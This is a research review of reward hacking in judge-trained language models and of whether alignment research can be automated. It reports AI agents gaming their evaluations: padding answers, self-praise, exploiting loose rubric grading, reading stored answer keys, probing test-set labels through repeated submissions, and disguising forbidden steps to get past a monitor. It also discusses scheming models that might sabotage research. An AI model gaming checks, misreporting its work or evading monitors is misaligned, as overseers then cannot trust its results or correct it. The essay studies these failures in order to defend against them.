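Agents trained against a judge have earned undeserved credit in several ways, and extra length is the best documented. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained models on medical and science questions with no length penalty, and their answers grew much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Goel and colleagues capped plans at 750 words to keep agents from gaining credit through length, but late in training the plans still contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect fooled the grader.

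Rewarding agents for citations encourages them to copy their sources. A source always supports a sentence copied from it word for word, so the sentence scores well on citation precision even if it adds nothing to the report.

Other exploits work because the judge applies its criteria loosely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited an answer with meeting a criterion and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a multi-part requirement. For example, if a criterion requires a literature review to name two datasets and compare them, the judge might give full credit for the names alone. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the right one. These proportions hardly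 changed during training, so the policy mostly exploited the same few errors more often.

Some policies tailor their wording to the judge in cruder ways, such as praising their own answers or adopting a flattering tone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier projects whose models learned to do this.

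An agent with access to files may be able to score well without doing the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that passed every test by reading stored answer keys, although their true pass rate was 68%. In another case, a model meant to improve a judge's instructions replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The evaluation software could not parse the judge's output, so it gave everything a 3 out of 5. These scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings were, so the system kept the broken version as its best. Wahi's systems rewrite prompts instead of changing the model's weights, but like reinforcement learning, they favor whatever scores highest.

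### Where the two scores diverge

The planning study by Goel and colleagues provides the clearest training curve for a research task. They had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the plans throughout training, using the same method as the training grader. Both scores rose at first, but near step 120 Claude's score began to diverge from the training grader's, which kept rising, so they chose the model from step 100.

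The graders also named the general guidelines that each plan violated, which shows where they disagreed. Lack of specific detail was the most common fault at the start. Both graders' assessments of it improved until about step 140, after which Claude's showed no further gains. The graders reached opposite verdicts on efficiency, which shows that an average over all the guidelines can hide a decline in one of them. Stopping training at step 100 avoided the general divergence, but the plans had already become more complex by then.

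Claude's score at step 100 is also slightly inflated, because Claude helped choose that step. The experts' preference for the trained model doesn't have this problem.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* that the training judge's score can keep rising well after a stronger judge's score has peaked. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions from a harder test set. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

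Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift that judge's curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. This rules out a constant penalty for the model's style, but not a penalty for something that becomes more common during training. They acknowledge this and point out that the late answers had become uniform and template-like, which a judge could reasonably mark down.

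GRPO itself may contribute to the decline. Late in the medical run, the training reward averaged 98%, meaning GPT-4o-mini graded nearly every answer as meeting nearly every criterion. The remaining differences in score were small and may have reflected inconsistent grading, but GRPO magnifies them.

Comparing rewards between runs is even riskier. DR Tulu's run without SFT earned high rewards but performed poorly. The evolving criteria may be partly responsible, because each run's criteria come partly from its own attempts, so rewards from different runs aren't on the same scale. For runs that started from the same model, however, Shao and colleagues found that reward usually correlated with benchmark scores.

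### A judge with a known flaw

In ordinary training, nobody knows all the judge's flaws or the true quality of an answer. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a flaw themselves. Their reward is

clean score + 0.5 × b,

where the clean score comes from a normal rubric judge, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either instruction-following tasks or HealthBench.

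The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. Wang and colleagues date the onset to the step at which the full reward has diverged from the clean score and many of the highest-scoring answers contain the feature. The odds ratio in the table compares how often good and poor answers contained the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

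| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking | Onset according to the detection agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | Step 482 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 | Step 383 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | Step 132 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | Step 454 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | Step 86 |
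| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 | Step 75 |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. Wang and colleagues suggest that as the policy learns to give good answers, it also uses such a feature more often, until the bonus becomes the main cause of the increase. Six cases are few, but the explanation is plausible. It would apply to exploits such as length, since thorough reports are often longer.

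Features usually spread fast once the policy had found them, but the fixed format did not. Even when asked to use that format, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage was not always obvious. Training with the clean reward raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The models that had learned to use certain words or blessings still scored 44.4 and 43.2, so a developer without the clean run for comparison might have concluded that training had worked modestly. The self-praising model dropped to 36.1.

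Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect from training logs when the hacking began. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and measures how common that feature is at different steps to narrow down when it took off. Across the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 in the fixed-format run, where the change was gradual. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected the hacking in every run. With Claude Opus as its model, its estimates were off by a total of 274 steps, 180 in the fixed-format run. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six cases.

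These results are promising for reviewing a finished run, but they are weaker evidence that the agent could catch hacking as it happens, because it was able to compare early answers with much later ones. The comparison also doesn't measure false alarms, because all six runs had been hacked. Each judge here had one added flaw with a large bonus, whereas real judges have several subtle flaws at once. Wang and colleagues leave combinations of flaws and larger policies to future work, and the clean score is also a language model's judgment.

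### Predicting which loophole comes first

A developer would prefer to know about a loophole before training begins. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one from a pattern's *exposure*, the number of undeserved rewards it can expect to earn in one training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts.

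Their training used 256 responses per step. Suppose the judge accepts one useless kind of answer 90% of the time, but the policy produces it in only 0.3% of responses. This kind earns about 0.7 rewards per step. If the judge accepts another useless kind 60% of the time and the policy produces it in 4% of responses, that kind earns about 6.1. The other kind should dominate the policy's responses sooner, even though the judge rejects it at a higher rate.

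Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with stored answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and seven language models took turns as the judge. The 14 patterns included near-empty answers and bare claims to be correct. The policy almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at rates from 0.3% to 4%.

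The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. In each of six further runs with just two planted patterns, the one with higher exposure again took hold first.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. A fine-tuned judge graded normal answers more accurately than the original judge, but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

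All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to these problems, so under GRPO an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. An undeserved reward therefore moves the policy most when honest success is rare. If the same holds for open-ended work, a judge's mistakes will matter most on the hardest research tasks.

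The method works only for patterns that someone already knows about and can count. Self-praise and copied sentences would suit it, but padding would be harder to measure because it comes in degrees. The tests covered only one small policy, and most relied on planting far more bad examples than ordinary fine-tuning data is likely to contain. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs another pattern later replaced it, usually one the judge accepted more often.

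Both this study and the one by Wang and colleagues imply that a judge can't be certified as safe on its own, because it may work with one policy and fail with another that more often produces the kind of answer the judge misgrades.

### How well the remedies work

A length cap keeps plans short, but there is little evidence that it improves them in other ways. PaperGym's uncapped plans became less sound, but that project differs from the planning study in too many ways to show how much a cap would have helped.

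Hiding the rubric from the policy is even less of a safeguard. Falck and colleagues hid Faraday's rubrics to discourage it from gaming them, and Goel and colleagues hid theirs too. This prevents an agent from copying criteria into its answer, but the policies in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* exploited rubrics they had not seen. A policy learns from the reward what the judge scores highly, especially when many questions share criteria such as clear organisation.

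DR Tulu's negative criteria reduced stray code in a small test, but the evolving criteria as a whole added little to its benchmark scores. Negative criteria also address only one exploit at a time. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two of their runs, a different pattern replaced it, and the first exploitation came only 10 and 20 steps later.

There is much better evidence for using a stronger judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a weak judge and a strong one, with otherwise identical settings. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. The table includes the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. It also includes the change in overall quality, which panel models rated on a seven-point scale by comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's,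 without a rubric.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench | Peaked at step 200, then fell | Still rising at the end |
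| Overall quality, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

Models trained with the strong judge exploited about a seventh as many judging errors, but judges without a rubric still found that these models got worse overall. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. This happened because the rubric's criteria mostly list things to include. Claude's preferences reversed in the same way on research plans outside machine learning, so the problem isn't limited to medical answers. However, the judges without a rubric are also language models, and no human evaluation has established which preference is right.

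The study used its panel only for evaluation, so it doesn't show whether training against several different judges would help. Faraday's reward averages three verdicts, but they all come from one model.

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that uses fewer resources. It ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't count on any one of them. The same criteria apply to every attempt at a question, which keeps the rewards comparable. A variant drops similar criteria together, because if two nearly identical criteria were each dropped independently half the time, at least one would still count 75% of the time.

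The table shows Claude's scores for the 8B model on the science test.

| Criteria dropped | Peak score | Average, steps 400–600 | Fall from the peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

The seven-point gain late in training is the largest in the study. On the medical test, the best gain was three points, for a 4B model. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In this example, keeping the standard model as it was at its peak would have given a far better result than training to the end with half the criteria dropped. Dropping criteria and stopping early work well together, because when the decline is slower, stopping a little late loses less performance.

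Early stopping therefore looks like the most effective remedy, as long as there is a reliable signal for when to stop. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model as a judge for this purpose. At Yang and colleagues' prices, such a judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks.

For developers with no stronger model to ask, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software then measures how probable the policy finds those same answers without the rubric:

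gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it.

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. This gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. But the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

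This signal indicates how well the policy has learned the rubric, but not whether the rubric is good. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric rated the resulting models worse than the starting model.

None of these methods would reliably catch an agent that reads stored answers. To catch one, Wahi recommends checks that don't depend on a language model's opinion. Agents should work in a sandbox without the answer keys, a failed mechanical check should override the judge's approval, and the tests should include a few cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. These precautions are sensible for any agent that runs code, but Wahi's evidence is a single-author field report, mostly on legal documents, with 9 to 100 cases per test suite. Mechanical checks also can't detect padding in a paragraph.

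### Does judging in hindsight help?

Falck and colleagues suggest that open-ended training may give agents less incentive to hack the reward. They argue that a scoring rule written in advance is a fixed target for manipulation, whereas "judging entire rollouts in hindsight is a moving target". They cite Faraday's more faithful replications as support, but say it remains to be seen whether the approach works at scale.

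A judge that reads the whole record can penalize a trick that nobody anticipated, such as setting a network's weights by hand when the task was to train it. A fixed formula that checks only the final curve would miss this.

Faraday's judge differs from the judges in the planning and medical studies in the evidence it can inspect, including code it can rerun. This evidence is a better reason to trust it than the fact that it grades finished work, because the other judges also graded finished work and policies learned to exploit them.

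Faraday's training target also changes less than the argument implies. Falck and colleagues describe one judge model and one rubric per task, and Faraday repeated its training tasks many times. Consistency makes a judge useful for training, but it also makes the judge exploitable, because a policy can learn which kinds of attempt score higher without access to the rubric or the judge's reasons. Faraday's judge consistently rewards some things that human raters don't prefer.

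Yang and colleagues came close to directly testing a moving target by changing the criteria at random at every step while keeping the same judge. The policy still drifted away from what the stronger judge valued, though more slowly. A similar test of Faraday would have human raters and a different company's model score attempts from successive checkpoints on randomly chosen tasks. If their scores levelled off while the training judge's kept rising, Faraday would have adapted to its judge too.

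## What the results imply for automating alignment research

Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and checking whether they do. Agents that could do some of this work would be valuable, because human alignment researchers are scarce and may not keep pace with AI progress. Nobody trained the agents described so far for this purpose. How much of their skill would carry over to alignment research depends largely on how people can check the work.

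In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first aims to improve a number. In the second, which he calls normal science, researchers judge experiments and hypotheses against data. In the third, conceptual research, they can only think and argue, because no test is available by the time they have to rely on the answer. Alignment research includes all three. When comparing it with the work agents have been trained to do, it helps to treat literature synthesis and planning as separate categories, since each has had its own kind of reward.

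| Kind of alignment research | Example | How to check it | Nearest trained agent | What would have to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a held-out measure | Find a training method that makes a model less deceptive | Test the model on a benchmark the researcher never saw | Faraday, and the idea generator trained on measured results | Improving the model's behaviour instead of exploiting the test |
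| Literature synthesis | Summarise the evidence that a model is safe to release | Compare each claim with its source | DR Tulu | Judging what many sources show together, as well as whether each supports its own sentence |
| Research planning | Design an experiment that would reveal dishonesty | Grade the plan against a published solution, or carry it out | The planning models by Goel and colleagues | Planning habits learned from problems that someone had already solved |
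| Conceptual argument | Explain why a safety method would still work on a far more capable model | Expert reading and debate | None, though idea generators trained on citations or ratings come closest | Telling a sound argument from a persuasive one |

These kinds of work depend on one another. An experiment on deception needs a benchmark, and the benchmark needs an argument that it measures deception in the situations that matter. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can settle this for a very advanced model by deploying it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Even the most measurable project therefore depends on some conceptual work, though someone may have already done it.

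### Anthropic's automated researchers

The most direct evidence comes from three projects that Anthropic and its fellowship programme published in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes models to remove safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with harmful requests).

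A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced a more ambitious project, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe in full. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People would face a similar problem in supervising AI smarter than themselves. In the main task, a model with half a billion parameters labelled which of two chat replies was better, and a model with four billion parameters learned from those labels, mistakes included. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

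(accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents could invent new methods and worked for a combined 800 hours. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test set.

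Unlimited scoring also made cheating easy. Each example had only two possible labels, so an agent could change one prediction, see whether the score rose, and learn the correct label. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, and on a coding task they ran the programs instead of training a model to judge them. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data even passed tests on a different set of questions, a standard way to catch shortcuts.

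Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had found on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. The best method worked on both tasks, while the other failed on coding. They also tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw a strong enough signal from the model, but for now the impressive result applies only to small models.

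### Ten failures with known benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. The version on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title is more accurate.

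For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared literature survey, proposed training methods and tried them on open models with two to seven billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, which it couldn't change once it saw the result. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or imitated a stronger model.

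Three to five benchmarks determined the score. For each one, the share of the gap that a method closes is

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose that a method closes 80% of the gap on two jailbreak benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%, and it would be zero if the method made no progress on the third. An agent therefore can't succeed by defending against one kind of attack. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on any of three tests of general ability.

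For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Beating the untrained model is a low bar, but other evidence also suggests that the improvements were real. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison on Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise, so using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

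Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures that the humans worked on. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, random error alone would make the top-scoring one look about 2.6 standard errors better than it was. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero, a problem that a single trial run might have revealed. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either.

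It is unclear how much agents still benefit from human direction. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from a human's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. But Wen and colleagues found that assigning each agent a different broad direction helped a lot, because agents without one soon converged on the same few approaches.

Cheating was rarer than in the weak-to-strong project. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that resembled a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case and may share the agents'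 blind spots.

Both studies prompted existing Claude models and let them build on earlier results, much as Si and colleagues did in their evolutionary search. No published study yet seems to train a model by reinforcement learning on alignment research, though the tasks that Chen and colleagues built would make this feasible. Running as many half-hour experiments as Faraday made attempts in training would use about 26,500 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation. That is similar to the pre-training run by Si and colleagues. But reinforcement learning didn't improve the best ideas their model produced, which matters because alignment researchers looking for a new method need one that works very well.

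### Would the training carry over?

The argument that research skills learned elsewhere will transfer to alignment needs four premises:

1. Checking alignment research is easier than producing it.
2. Enough good papers exist to write rubrics from.
3. Research skill carries over from one field to another.
4. Mistakes show up in held-out tests.

For known failures, checking a solution is clearly easier than finding one. A benchmark can score a method that nobody understands, and Wen and colleagues report that verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than the researchers would have needed to come up with them. The advantage is much smaller for conceptual arguments. Carlsmith notes that people have a weak record of settling disagreements in philosophy and futurism, where they can't test their answers either.

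Deciding whether a new model is safe may be harder still, because it means combining many studies whose errors could be related. Suppose each of ten studies would miss a dangerous model half the time. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the figure rises to about 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with agents, since copies of one model share weights and training data. A judge that grades papers one at a time, as the rubric judges do, would not detect the shared assumption.

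There are probably enough papers for empirical work, since the machine-learning planner needed only several thousand and Faraday far fewer, but their quality is a bigger concern. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few experts, who disagree about which existing work is good. A rubric drawn from a mistaken paper would train the agent to repeat the mistake. No paper contains a proven way to align AI far more capable than people, so rubrics for that problem can't be drawn from a known solution.

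Agents trained on machine-learning research need to generalise only a little to do alignment research that consists of machine-learning experiments. Results for less similar fields are mixed, since training on machine-learning papers hardly improved plans for medical studies. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. This could work, because both tasks require an understanding of what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict flawed tests, and people lack the judgement needed to tell whether it can design good ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on completed research projects whose right answers are known but which are too recent to be in the model's training data.

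Held-out tests caught some mistakes in Anthropic's studies but missed the shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data. Rubric-trained models can also look better or worse depending on whether the held-out judge uses the rubric. Tests can also cover only failures that someone has thought of. In most sciences, later work corrects errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because developers may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument is strongest for models that could cause irreversible harm. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch.

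### Measurable problems and persuasive mistakes

Wen and colleagues make the strongest case for starting with problems whose results can be scored. Handing well-defined problems to agents gives researchers more time for vaguer ones, which helps even if agents never learn to solve those. The main human task then becomes designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. Agents may not even need good research taste if they can try many different directions with few resources. Weak-to-strong supervision is an especially attractive target, because a general solution would let people train models on tasks whose results nobody can score.

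This is a good reason to automate measurable work now. Extending the approach to unscored tasks is more speculative, because the agents found their best methods by repeatedly checking a score based on correct labels, which those tasks wouldn't have. A method found this way might still work without the labels, but one such method brought no clear gain in production, so even an easier transfer is uncertain.

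Alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the opposing case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). He compares the plan to a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who ask AI to solve alignment would be in the same position, and that making the AI more capable or more honest wouldn't fix this.

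In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, show that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. A manager concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, although the answer has nothing to do with what the plan would cause. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. People can't correct them by trying again, because they don't know anything went wrong. He recommends that the people involved learn more about alignment themselves, and he thinks even partial expertise would help.

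*The Case Against AI Control Research* describes further ways to fail that don't depend on the AI's ability. A company might never ask its alignment team to use the AI on the problem, or might want the team mainly for appearances. It might ask in good faith but then implement the team's solution in a simplified form that doesn't work.

The strongest reply to Wentworth is that people successfully rely on doctors and engineers whose work they couldn't do themselves. Current agents also produce bad work that specialists can recognise, as when reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. But those reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which fits Wentworth's view that the person checking needs expertise.

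Carlsmith considers the argument that if people can recognise a good solution to alignment when a colleague finds it, they should be able to recognise one from an AI. He answers that people usually have other reasons to trust a colleague, such as evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to do good research. With an AI, they may need to examine the work more closely or learn more about how the model behaves.

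His own proposal lies between the two positions. Agents would first automate empirical research, where experiments can correct them, and then use that research to develop better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to estimate how it will do on problems too hard to check.

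Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the current kind of empirical work would be enough to build agents as good as the best human alignment researchers. He expects that making superintelligence safe will also take conceptual advances. This part of his argument assumes that the models aren't scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals). A scheming model could behave well in all these experiments and then sabotage the research that mattered.

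Bowkis and colleagues also set scheming aside, but they are more pessimistic. They doubt that a model's success on problems with known answers can show how it will do on problems without them, unless researchers understand generalisation much better. Carlsmith's experiments would provide some of that understanding, though researchers would still have to trust the model on problems without known answers. So far there is better evidence for the first half of his plan than for the second. Chen and colleagues show that agents can do useful empirical work, but agents have come closest to improving oversight itself in weak-to-strong supervision, where they succeeded only with small models.

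### A small model directing a larger one

Faraday directs a much larger model and gets better replications than that model produces alone. This might suggest that weaker models can already supervise stronger ones, and Falck and colleagues describe it as "successful oversight of a more powerful model by a less powerful one". They add that people can read Faraday's reasoning, but not that of the commercial model behind Codex.

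The result does show that a small model can learn to get better work out of a larger one. Faraday did what an overseer should do when it stopped Codex from setting a network's weights by hand. But it learned to do this from GPT-5.5, which acted as a judge with privileged information and also powered Codex at the end of training. So a strong model taught the weak one to supervise, and people overseeing AI more capable than themselves would not have such a teacher.

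Falck and colleagues also didn't measure how often Faraday notices bad work. They could test this by secretly instructing the coding agent to plant errors, then counting how many Faraday finds and how often it rejects sound work. As far as anyone knows, Codex wasn't trying to hide anything, so its shortcuts were probably easier to spot than deliberate sabotage would be.

Chen and colleagues tried a different form of weak-to-strong supervision. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model (158 compared with 156 on a general index of capabilities). In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet had also been optimising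 for the same audit, so the model might do less well on a new one. The experiment shows that a slightly weaker model can raise a stronger one's score, but because Petri did the checking, it doesn't test whether the weaker model could recognise a failure that Petri misses.
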